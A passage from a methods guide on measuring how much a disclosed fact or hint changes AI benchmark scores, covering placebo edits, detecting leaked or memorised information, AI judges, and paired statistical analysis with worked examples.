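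The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the staged version also changes which model chooses the option. When each model matched its own written answer to the options, the gap was 21.2 points, so 9.1 points of the narrowing appeared only when GPT-4o did the matching. The staged version also hides the question when the options appear, which removes information as well as delaying it. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.7% on the standard test, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so its standard score may be a poor measure of what it knew. A cleaner test of timing would have the same model answer without the options and then choose among them in a second turn, with the question still visible.

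### Choosing a placebo version

The designer should begin by listing everything that the disclosing edit changes, including length, position, format and the number of turns. The placebo should change the same things and leave the relevant facts alone. Common cases are:

| Edit that changes the disclosure | Placebo version |
|---|---|
| Adds a sentence | Adds an equally long, true but useless sentence in the same place |
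| Replaces some words | Rewords a similar share of the same passage |
| Removes a sentence | Removes an equally long, irrelevant sentence |
| Adds a document | Adds an unrelated document of the same length and format |
| Spreads facts over several turns | Gives all the facts in one turn, after the same number of unrelated turns |

Filler should be ordinary visible text, because blank space and masking can have large effects of their own. It should not contain other questions or statements that compete with the evidence, unless the hint does too.

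With a placebo, the designer can split the total gap into two parts. Suppose a system solves 50% of lamp puzzles in the plain version, 54% with the placebo and 70% with the hint. The carrier accounts for 4 of the 20 points and the fact for the other 16. This assumes that the extra text has the same effect with or without the fact, which may not be true, since a system might attend more to a useful sentence than to a useless one.

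For the lamp hint, a suitable placebo is "The table lists switches 1 and 3 separately." It has the same number of words as the hint and mentions the same switches, but gives no information beyond the table. A system might still guess that the prompt mentions those switches because they matter. To find out, the designer can write a placebo for each of the six pairs of switches and run all six on every puzzle. If the system does better when the placebo names switches 1 and 3 than when it names other pairs, it is using the mention as a clue. The difference between the system's scores with the hint and with the placebo naming switches 1 and 3 then shows how much saying "only these affect the lamp" adds to naming them.

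Finally, the designer should write the hint in several ways, each with its own placebo. One version might put the fact in a sentence above the table and another in a note below it. If the effect is similar across versions, the average is a reasonable estimate of how much the fact changes that system's score. If the effect is 16 points with one wording and 3 with another, the designer should report both.

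## Checking that withheld information is really withheld

When a withheld fact leaks into the plain version, the measured effect shrinks. The leak is easy to miss because the runs still finish normally and the scores look plausible, so a researcher may conclude that the fact is useless when the system relied on it in both versions.

A system may remember the withheld fact from training, infer it from the rest of the prompt, or find it in a file, a tool's output or a grader's feedback. Such leaks can shrink the measured effect of providing the fact, but some exaggerate it. For example, if a hint reminds a model of a solution it has memorised, the score can rise by more than the hint's information alone would account for.

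### Memory of public problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. Each task describes a problem with the code, and hidden tests check whether a system has fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. In one task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task included the possibility that developers had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, so leaving the name out of the description did not withhold it from the model.

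OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official fixes, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced an official fix or exact details of a description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when the prompt gave only the task's identifier. The post gives no count of such tasks, so it doesn't show how much the scores rose because of memorization.

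In that post, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure had found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later re-examined that benchmark too, after leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models could account for much of that rise, and it's impossible to tell from pass rates alone how much memorization contributed.

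Comparing a system's successful solutions with the official ones is a weaker check than asking the system for the official ones. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, found that 44 of 204 successful fixes had no line in common with the official changes, and most of the others overlapped only partly. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar comparison. But a system that remembers the idea behind a fix can write it with different code, and both papers acknowledge that their comparisons can't rule out memorisation.

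### The same facts under invented names

Changing the names is one way to make memory useless. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had language models write them up as more than 6,000 linked pages. They made two copies of this collection, one with the real names and one in which every named person, place and organisation has an invented name and all dates shift by the same amount. The connections between the facts are the same in both. For example, the actor Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver, which is named after George Vancouver. In the invented world, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, which is named after Altheon Metronis.

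The researchers wrote 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several pages, with two versions of each question, one using real names and one using invented names. The *knowledge advantage gap* is their term for the score with real names minus the score with invented names. The table gives GPT-5-mini's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how well the words in its answers match those in the correct answers.

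| What the model could read | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Results of repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the needed documents, plus others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The top and bottom rows form a two-by-two design, with real or invented names and with or without the documents. Supplying the documents raises the score by 66.5 points with real names and by 89.9 points with invented ones. A researcher who tested only real names would therefore have underestimated the documents' effect by 23.4 points, because the model had already memorized some of their contents.

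In another task, the model had to reach a target page by following links. With real names, letting GPT-5-mini read the pages as well as the links raised its success rate only from 50.8% to 52.3%, which could easily be chance. With invented names, it raised the rate from 19.8% to 30.6%. The text was useful, but with real names the model could often do without it. In one run, a model reasoned that the page for Ghent probably links to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

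A difference of differences also removes some side effects of renaming. Suppose unfamiliar names lower a model's score by three points whether or not it has the documents. Both gaps would then be three points too large, and subtracting one from the other would cancel the error. This works only if the drop is the same in both rows, which can't be true here because the score with invented names and no documents is already too close to zero to fall by three points.

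### Does renaming change only memory?

Renaming also changed what the search tool found. After one search, the top five results contained 56.1% of the needed pages when the names were real and 45.0% when they were invented. The 25.4-point gap in that row therefore reflects both the model's memory and a difference in the evidence it received. Gu and colleagues identify search quality as a main cause of the gaps. The search tool also relies on language models, so it may work better with names that appeared in their training data.

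Renaming seems to have had a further effect even when models had all the needed documents. If it only took away useful memories, it could not raise scores. GPT-5-mini scored two points higher with invented names, which could be chance, but gpt-oss-20b scored 10.3 points higher and gpt-oss-120b 9.2 points higher. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real world distract models from the text they are given. Unusual names may also be easier to find in a long prompt, or the pages may read slightly better with invented names because the researchers generated that copy first and then put the real names back. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

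Some new names also hint at the original. Renaming Tokyo as "Torioka" would still suggest Japan. A page about einsteinium would reveal that the element is named after Einstein even if he had been given a new name, so the researchers removed such pages. They also showed each renamed page to GPT-5-mini, said that it described something real under a false name, and asked what it was. They dropped every page that the model identified. This test is stricter than the benchmark, because the benchmark never mentions that the names have been changed. A stronger model might recognise more of the pages, though, so a researcher testing one should repeat the check with it.

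### Putting the answer into the training data

A problem's presence in the training data doesn't show how much it changed the score. Singh measured that effect by training two copies of each model on the answers to opposite halves of his 2,048 tasks. Both copies received the same amount of training, so extra training can't explain a difference between them. Each task gives the model an arbitrary key, which a private list matches to one of four possible values. A program inserts the model's chosen value into a database query or a Python function and runs the code on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if one value produced the right output every time and each of the other three failed on at least a quarter of the hidden data.

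Singh also tested a paraphrase of each task and a version with different names for the tables or data fields. The table shows how many percentage points exposure added in each form:

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Original task | Paraphrase | Renamed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
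| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

None of the 95% intervals for these twelve effects includes zero. Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so rewording a leaked problem may not be enough to protect a benchmark. However, the key and its value were the same in all three forms, so a model could recognise the key and ignore the surrounding text. Paraphrasing an ordinary problem, by contrast, changes the words that might trigger a memory. Renaming the data roughly halved the largest effect, which suggests that the surrounding text mattered in some cases.

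The effects are also small for facts that a model had seen 32 times in each of two formats. If a model either recalls a value or guesses among the four, these scores imply that it recalled about 4% to 14% of the facts. A fact can therefore appear many times in the training data without the model being able to use it.

Ordinary contamination could have a larger or smaller effect than Singh measured. His keys are arbitrary, so nothing else a model knows can help it remember them. A real bug fix may appear alongside discussions, release notes and similar code, which could make it easier to recall, or it may appear only once among far more text, which could make it harder. Singh cites an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues in which the effect depended on how many copies of the test set were in the training data. A model that half-remembers the method for an ordinary problem can also sometimes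 work out the rest, which isn't possible with Singh's tasks. His figures show that exposure can raise a score, but researchers shouldn't use them to correct scores on other benchmarks.

### Facts an agent can guess or look up

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the information in it. In one payroll task from *LHAW*, an instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings is deleted. The prompt still includes a request for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so an agent could probably infer what to calculate.

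*LHAW* tries to anticipate this by having a language model score each removable detail. *Criticality* is 1 if using the wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. *Guessability* is 0 if an agent could not recover the detail, 0.5 if it could discover it, and 1 if the detail is obvious. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file gets a priority of 1, because the agent can't guess it. An equally critical input file gets 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing a folder's contents.

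These scores are only predictions, so *LHAW* also sorts removals by the results of its trial runs. It calls a removal *outcome-critical* if every trial fails, *benign* if every trial succeeds, and *divergent* if the results vary. In a later test on tasks that require many tools, Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved the full version of every task, solved 14% of the outcome-critical tasks, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones without asking questions. Some of this pattern is to be expected, because the categories are based on agents' results.

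One agent may also recover a withheld detail that another can't. On 31 outcome-critical software tasks, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Sonnet may have found clues in the code or remembered the public projects, or some tasks may have been labeled outcome-critical only because earlier agents were unlucky. Even if older systems failed to find a fact, a designer can't assume that a new one will fail too.

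The way a designer removes a detail can also affect the score. On 233 edited workplace tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when the detail was deleted but 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. The researchers observed that vague phrases often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions. A vague phrase may therefore mislead the agent as well as withhold the fact, as some of the edits in *AM-Bench* did.

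Agents can also find answers in places the designer forgot about. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how software agents use memories from earlier sessions, reran its experiments after an audit for such leaks. In the new runs, each agent worked in a separate container, an isolated environment that held only the task's files and the login details it needed, with no reference solutions, scoring material or logs. The containers still had network access, so an agent might find the official solution online if the task was based on public software. *SWE Atlas* recommends turning off internet access in future runs for this reason.

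### What an AI judge can see

Leaks can also affect the grader. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the information given to an AI judge changes its ratings. Agents wrote tests for known bugs without seeing the fixes, and a judge rated each agent's work from a record of what it did. A good test had to fail on the faulty code, pass after the official fix, and still fail after an unrelated change. Only 208 of the 1,255 attempts met this standard.

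The researchers measured the judge's *discrimination*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen good attempt above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the results for their main judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, which rated the same attempts in all four conditions:

| What the judge saw | Discrimination | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the agent's work | 0.728 | – |
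| Record and official fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| Record and result on the faulty code | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| Record without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

The official fix was expected to be the dangerous leak, but showing it to the judge made little or no difference. The judge's discrimination rose much more when it was told whether the submitted test had run and failed on the faulty code. Every good test has to run and fail there, and 533 of the attempts did not, so the judge could rate those attempts low without examining the agents' work any more closely. Anyone who saw only the discrimination score of 0.831 would overestimate how well the judge assesses that work.

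A more capable judge might make better use of the official fix, so the small effect may not hold for current models. Measuring how each piece of information affects the judge is safer than guessing which ones are harmless. A matched benchmark should also hide from the judge which version the system received. Otherwise, the judge might mark the same answer more strictly when the system had the hint.

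### Checks to run on the plain version

The simplest check is to ask for the withheld fact. For the lamp puzzle, the designer can start a new conversation, give the puzzle's name but not its table, and ask which two switches matter. A guess will be right one time in six, so a system that does much better over many puzzles must have another source. For facts that are easier to guess, the designer can measure how often guesses succeed by asking the same question about new problems. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is absent, because one prompt may not be enough to bring out a memory (OpenAI tried many for some memories), and a model may use a fact that it doesn't give when asked.

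Next, the designer can remove the problem's data and leave everything else in place, including file names and instructions. In the lamp puzzle, that means deleting the eight rows and still asking for the eight predictions. The score should fall to what a good guesser would get, which can be above 50%. In this puzzle, always answering "off" gets six of the eight right. Gu and colleagues give an example of a benchmark that would now fail this check. The questions in *MuSiQue*, from 2021, were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text, but Llama 3.3 70B, a later model, scores over 26 out of 100 on them without it.

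Shuffling labels can show whether a system is using the data it receives. If the designer shuffles the lamp's states among the eight rows, the table usually no longer supports the original rule. A system that keeps predicting according to that rule across many shuffled puzzles must be getting the rule from somewhere other than the table. The designer can also renumber the switches throughout a puzzle, which doesn't change its difficulty. If the score falls, the system was probably relying on the original numbers. In multiple-choice tasks, the order of the options needs to be varied too. Singh showed the four values in four different orders so that a preference for one position would not be mistaken for knowledge.

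Newly generated problems are the best protection against memorised answers. The designer runs the generating program again after the model's training ends, then compares the hint's effect on the old and new problems. If the hint adds 5 points on the public problems and 20 on the new ones, memorised answers have probably hidden much of the hint's value on the public set. The two sets contain different problems, so each must be large enough for chance differences in difficulty to average out. When there is no generating program, a designer may be able to turn existing problems into templates, as *GSM-Symbolic* does with school mathematics. New problems don't prevent leaks through files or context, though. A model that trained on earlier puzzles from the same program may also have learned the program's patterns, such as always choosing two switches.

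If a check finds a leak that the designer can't fix, the designer has to drop the affected problem from both versions. A correct answer to the plain version isn't enough reason to drop a problem, because the system may have worked the answer out. Suppose a system solves 50 of 100 problems without a hint, and those 50 plus 20 more with it. The hint adds 20 points. If the designer discards the first 50, the system solves none of the remaining 50 without the hint and 20 with it, so the hint appears to add 40 points. To avoid this, the designer should use a separate test to decide which problems to drop, as Gu and colleagues did when they asked a model to identify the renamed pages.

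## Running the versions and analysing the pairs

Any difference in how a researcher runs two versions can change the gap between their scores. Both versions therefore need the same release of the model, temperature, tools, token budget and rule for retrying failed runs. For agents, the harness around the model matters most, and switching it can change a score more than many hints do. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

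### Keeping the runs alike

Epoch AI also ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores on GPQA-Diamond. Some hosts returned errors when they received too many requests, and others cut answers short. If such a fault occurs while only the hinted version is running, it looks like an effect of the hint. To prevent this, the researcher can shuffle the problems and run all versions of each one, in random order, before moving to the next.

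A token limit can widen the gap even when it is the same for both versions. A system without the hint may need to reason for longer and so reach the limit more often. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, which is more than some hosts allow. The limit should be high enough that almost no run reaches it, and the researcher should report how many runs in each version reached it.

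Retries can favour one version too, because a version that gets more attempts has more chances to produce a usable answer. Singh retried a run only if the connection failed, and counted a completed but invalid answer as wrong. He also used the same random seeds and the same orders of the four options for both copies of each model. Batzoglou sometimes reran a problem until the model gave a usable answer, whether or not it was correct, and didn't keep a full record of the number of attempts.

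The scorer's strictness about format can matter even more. In the versions of *ReplaySCM* with extra tables, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the formatting instructions exactly in 95% of problems with the order and 73% without it. Batzoglou's scorer could still extract an answer from 98% of problems with the order and 95% without it. A scorer that accepted only the exact format would have rejected many more answers in the version without the order than in the version with it, and the gap between the two scores would have included those formatting failures.

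### A worked analysis

Suppose a system attempts 200 lamp puzzles once with the hint and once without it:

| | Solved without the hint | Failed without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the hint** | 90 | 40 |
| **Failed with the hint** | 15 | 55 |

It solves 130 puzzles with the hint (65%) and 105 without it (52.5%), so the effect is 12.5 percentage points.

To find the uncertainty, give each solved puzzle a score of 1 and each failure 0, then subtract the score without the hint from the score with it. The difference is +1 for 40 puzzles, −1 for 15 and 0 for the other 145. The variance of these differences is their average square minus the square of their average, or 55/200 − 0.125² = 0.259. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured effect, is then

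$$\sqrt{0.259/200} = 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 5.4 to 19.6 points.

If the two scores came from different sets of 200 puzzles, the researcher would have to add their variances. A score of 0 or 1 with average $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the sum is 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.477. The standard error would be 4.9 points, and the interval would run from 2.9 to 22.1. An unmatched design would need about 370 puzzles per version, or 740 runs instead of 400, to bring the standard error down to 3.6 points.

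The general formula shows where the saving comes from. If A is the score with the hint and B the score without it,

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

The covariance is positive when the system tends to solve the same puzzles in both versions. Here it is 90/200 − 0.65 × 0.525 = 0.109, and subtracting twice that from 0.477 gives 0.259.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the effect, using only the 55 puzzles on which the versions disagree. If the hint made no difference, each of these puzzles would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The test statistic is (40 − 15)²/(40 + 15) = 11.4. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value this large only about once in 1,000 experiments. When the versions disagree on only a few puzzles, the researcher should calculate the coin-toss probability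 exactly.

Researchers should publish all four counts, because the two totals are not enough for this analysis. GPT-5.4 fitted the tables in 58 of Batzoglou's 100 shared problems with the order and 62 without it. Given only those totals, the results could differ on as few as 4 problems or as many as 80, so the standard error of the difference could be anywhere from 2.0 to 8.9 points. Even when totals are similar, many individual answers can differ. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that pairs of models that all scored above 60% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

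### When pairing gains little

The gain from pairing depends on how closely the two scores are related. If, with the hint, the system still solved every puzzle it had solved without it, the same totals would give a standard error of 2.3 points. If success on one version of a puzzle were unrelated to success on the other, the standard error would be 4.9 points, the same as without pairing.

The correlation between paired scores is weak when the puzzles are all about equally hard, or when the system's answers vary a lot between runs. It can be negative if the hint helps on puzzles the system usually fails and confuses it on those it usually solves. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to report.

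Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the usual starting point for this kind of analysis, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Miller compares two models on the same questions, but the formula works equally well for two versions on the same system. With $n$ problems and $K$ runs of each version, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_H^2}{K}\right)}.$$

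Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the disclosure effect across problems, and $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the variances of the score between runs of the same prompt, with the fact revealed and hidden respectively. Running each prompt more times reduces only the contribution from $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$.

Suppose two-thirds of the variance of 0.259 in the example comes from variation between runs. Running each version five times would cut the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.5, but more runs could never bring it below 2.1. With the same 2,000 runs, the researcher could instead test 1,000 puzzles once in each version, for a standard error of 1.6. New problems are therefore the better use of runs when a program can generate them easily, though repeated runs are more useful when people have to write each problem.

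Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs typically exceeded variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the results by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

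Wang also gives a rule of thumb for planning that the paired variance is often close to the variance of one model's score. In the lamp example, this predicts a standard error of about 3.5 points, close to the true 3.6. But the rule comes from comparisons between models, and two versions of one problem may be more or less closely related. A small pilot with several runs per version can show which.

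Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between runs. Doing so changes the system that the researcher is measuring, and may only replace variation between runs with variation between questions. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right in 60% of runs and another right in 40%. At temperature zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong, so the runs agree but the scores on the two questions are further apart.

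The same formula gives the number of problems a benchmark needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, that number is about 7.85 times the variance in the large brackets, divided by $\delta^2$. With the variance in the lamp example, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 810 puzzles with one run per version. Under Miller's stated assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between models takes about 730 questions. Miller suggests about 1,000 because an arithmetic slip makes the variance 1/9 instead of 1/12.

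### Resampling whole problems

When each problem has several runs or paraphrases, the easiest way to get an interval is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws 200 problems at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the effect for that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must include every version, paraphrase and run of the chosen problem, because these are not independent, and five runs of 200 puzzles can't be counted as 1,000 puzzles.

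Treating related results as independent makes them look more certain than they are. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tests models under three conditions on 15 tasks, with five attempts at each. Its bootstrap draws whole tasks, and the paper reports that intervals calculated from separate attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. The problem can also arise between questions. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. If several lamp puzzles use the same rule with different tables, the bootstrap should draw rules instead of puzzles.

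A bootstrap over problems estimates the uncertainty in the average score across all the problems the generating process can produce. Rerunning the same problems and measuring how much the average changes gives a smaller figure, because it leaves out the variation that comes from which problems are in the benchmark. Wang points out that this smaller figure is enough only for a researcher who cares about those particular problems.

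Another useful check is to run one version twice and analyse the results as if they came from two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, comparing two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so an analysis that regularly finds an effect must be faulty. The check also helps to interpret the 15 puzzles that the system solved only without the hint. If two runs of the plain version produce about 15 such reversals, there is no sign that the hint did harm.

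Adding more problems narrows the confidence interval around a score, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from using an AI judge, because another judge would have given a different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In a matched comparison, a judge that is equally strict with both versions distorts the result less, since much of the effect of its strictness cancels out. But a judge might give higher scores to the style of answers that a hint produces, so repeating the scoring with several judges and sets of instructions is safer.

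A disclosure ladder with four versions has six possible comparisons, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's approach from two models to any number and corrects for multiple comparisons. The same method can be used to compare versions. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these analyses, re-examines a public model ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are no longer significant after the correction.

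Singh used Holm's procedure for his four main tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A designer who names one main comparison in advance needs no correction for it.

### Counting a pair only when both answers are right

Some benchmarks give credit for a pair only if the system gets both items right. Kong and Li scored their pairs of causal questions this way. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three small language models. The classifiers' accuracy, averaged over the possible labels, was about 65%, but they labelled both prompts correctly in only 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs.

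In a matched pair, this score measures whether the system can solve the problem both with and without the fact. The score is useful when the added information, such as a user's mistaken opinion, should make no difference. In the lamp example, the system solves both versions of 90 puzzles, so it scores 45%.

This score can't replace the disclosure effect. If the system had solved 15 puzzles only with the hint and 40 only without it, the hint would have lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points, but the pair score would still be 45%. The pair score also falls as the number of versions grows. A system that solves each version in 80% of runs, with independent errors, gets two out of two versions right 64% of the time and four out of four right 41% of the time.

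### Comparing effects between models

Suppose a hint triples every model's odds of solving a problem, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 50% of problems without the hint rises to 75%, one that solves 5% rises to about 14%, and one that solves 95% rises to about 98%. The effects are about 25, 9 and 3 percentage points, although the hint multiplied the odds by the same factor each time. A small effect near 0% or 100% may therefore only reflect that the same change in odds moves the score less there.

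Batzoglou's results show that the choice of scale can change which model seems to depend more on a fact. Hiding the order lowered the share of held-out worlds that Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced from 66% to 38%, and the share that Kimi K2 Thinking reproduced from 10% to 3%. Gemini lost more points (about 27, against 7 for Kimi), but Kimi lost a larger fraction of its score (almost three-quarters, against two-fifths for Gemini). Kimi's odds of reproducing a world also fell by a slightly larger factor, although its figures rest on few successes.

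Whether to use points or odds depends on the question. Points suit someone deciding whether to supply the order to a model, because they show how many more problems it would solve. A researcher claiming that one model relies on the order more than another should check that the ranking is the same in points and in odds. If it isn't, easier or harder problems that bring both models' scores closer to 50% would give a fairer comparison.

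### Looking only at the successes

Researchers sometimes compare only successful runs, for example to see how well the answers hold up in new situations. This can undo the matching, because the system may succeed on different problems in each version.

Batzoglou reports how often formulas that fitted the training tables also reproduced every held-out world:

| Model | Order given | Order hidden |
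|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 58 (69%) | 31 of 62 (50%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 of 37 (78%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |

Gemini completely solved 29 problems with the order and only 11 without it, although the percentages make its formulas look more reliable without the order. The 11 that it could still fit were probably among the easiest, and it may have done just as well on them with the order. GPT-5.4's percentages have the same weakness, since its 58 and 62 problems need not be the same ones. The safe comparison is between the numbers of complete successes out of all 100 problems.

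Averages of other quantities can mislead in the same way. Suppose the system in the lamp example uses 4,000 tokens on each puzzle it solves without the hint. With the hint, it uses 3,000 on each of the 90 puzzles it solves in both versions, and 10,000 on each of the 40 harder ones it solves only with the hint. The average over solved puzzles rises from 4,000 to about 5,150, so the hint seems to make the system work longer. But on each of the 90 puzzles it solves in both versions, the system uses 1,000 fewer tokens with the hint. Comparing those 90 puzzles is fair, but the result applies only to puzzles the system can solve without help.

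### What hiring audits show about pass marks

Economists have used matched pairs to test for discrimination. In a hiring audit, two equally qualified applicants of different races apply for the same job. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) sorts the results into the same four groups as the lamp example: both applicants got the job, neither did, only the first did, or only the second did.

Heckman, working with Peter Siegelman, argued that such audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists. Suppose employers hire anyone whose total quality seems to exceed a fixed standard, and the part of quality that isn't visible on the application has the same average in both groups but varies more in one. If the researchers give both applicants weak qualifications, an applicant exceeds the standard only if the unseen part is exceptionally good, which is more common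 in the group that varies more. That group then gets more offers, even from employers who treat everyone alike. If both applicants have strong qualifications, an applicant falls short only if the unseen part is very poor, which is also more common in that group, so it gets fewer offers.

A pass mark in a benchmark can have the same effect. Suppose a system writes programs that pass 60% of their tests on average, with or without a hint, but the hint makes it try bolder approaches, so the results vary more. Suppose also that the results follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points without the hint and 20 with it. If a program must pass 80% of its tests to count as a success, the hint raises the success rate from 2% to 16%. If the pass mark is 40%, the hint lowers the success rate from 98% to 84%.

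Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, replied that researchers can correct for this if they vary the applicants' qualifications. When unseen quality varies more in one group, a better qualification makes less difference to whether its members meet the standard. Comparing the effect of qualifications in each group therefore shows how much more unseen quality varies in one than in the other. A statistical model can then separate that difference from discrimination. The method assumes that unseen quality follows a bell curve and that employers value each qualification equally in both groups. Researchers can partly test the second assumption by varying several qualifications, whose effects should all have the same ratio between the groups.

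The correction changes some conclusions. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to ten earlier studies. The housing studies still showed evidence of discrimination, but just over half the labour market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

The criticism is less damaging for benchmarks. An audit uses the gap in job offers to infer how employers value the two groups, which nobody can observe directly. In a benchmark, success itself is often what matters. If a program is useful only when it passes 80% of its tests, a hint that raises the success rate from 2% to 16% has a real benefit, even though average quality is unchanged. That increase does not show that the hint improved the typical program, or that it would help with a different pass mark.

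A benchmark designer can also usually look at the scores behind the pass mark, which Neumark had to model statistically. In the versions of *ReplaySCM* with extra tables, DeepSeek V4 Pro's formulas reproduced 49% of the individual tables with the order and 37% without it. The pass rate alone doesn't show this improvement, since the model fitted every table in 14 problems with the order and 17 without it. That difference of three problems could easily be chance, and the larger set of legal answers may have helped the model when the order was hidden.

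## When only part of the set is matched

Some benchmarks have both versions for only a fraction of their problems. In others, the two versions use the same template with different numbers, or the same problem with different evidence. Researchers can still learn something about the value of a fact from such a set, but they first have to work out how much of the score gap the mismatch could have caused.

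### Problems with only one version

*ReplaySCM* has two pools of 250 problems, one with the order of the variables and one without it, but the pools share only 100 latent problems. A researcher can estimate the effect of the order by comparing the full pools or by comparing the two versions of the 100 shared problems. The table shows the gap from each comparison for some of the models Batzoglou tested, and the gap these imply for the other 150 problems in each pool. Each gap is the percentage-point difference in the share of problems for which a model fitted the tables.

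| Model | Full pools | Shared 100 | Other 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4 | 30 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8 | 26 | 17.3 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.6 | −4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.6 | 1 | 12.0 |

The last column comes from subtracting the counts on the shared problems from the totals. Claude Opus 4.6 fitted the tables in 160 of the 250 problems with the order and 104 without it. On the shared problems it fitted 58 and 28, which leaves 102 and 76 for the other 150. The gap on those is (102 − 76)/150, or 17.3 points.

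The 17.3-point difference on the other problems compares 150 problems with a different 150, so it may partly reflect how hard each group was. If the order raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 30 points on those problems too, the 150 without the order must have been easier. With the order hidden in both groups, the share of problems the model fitted would have been 12.7 points higher for them than for the first 150. If the two groups were equally hard, the order raised the score by only 17.3 points. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the order helped less on these problems.

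Both explanations are plausible because the shared problems differ from the rest. They belong to a later batch, for which the generating program ruled out wrong formulas more strictly. Batzoglou compared this batch with the first one for five models. In the later batch, the models reproduced 8.7 points more of the held-out worlds with the order and 9.1 points fewer without it. The stricter filtering may have made the order more valuable, or the later batch may contain a different mix of problems.

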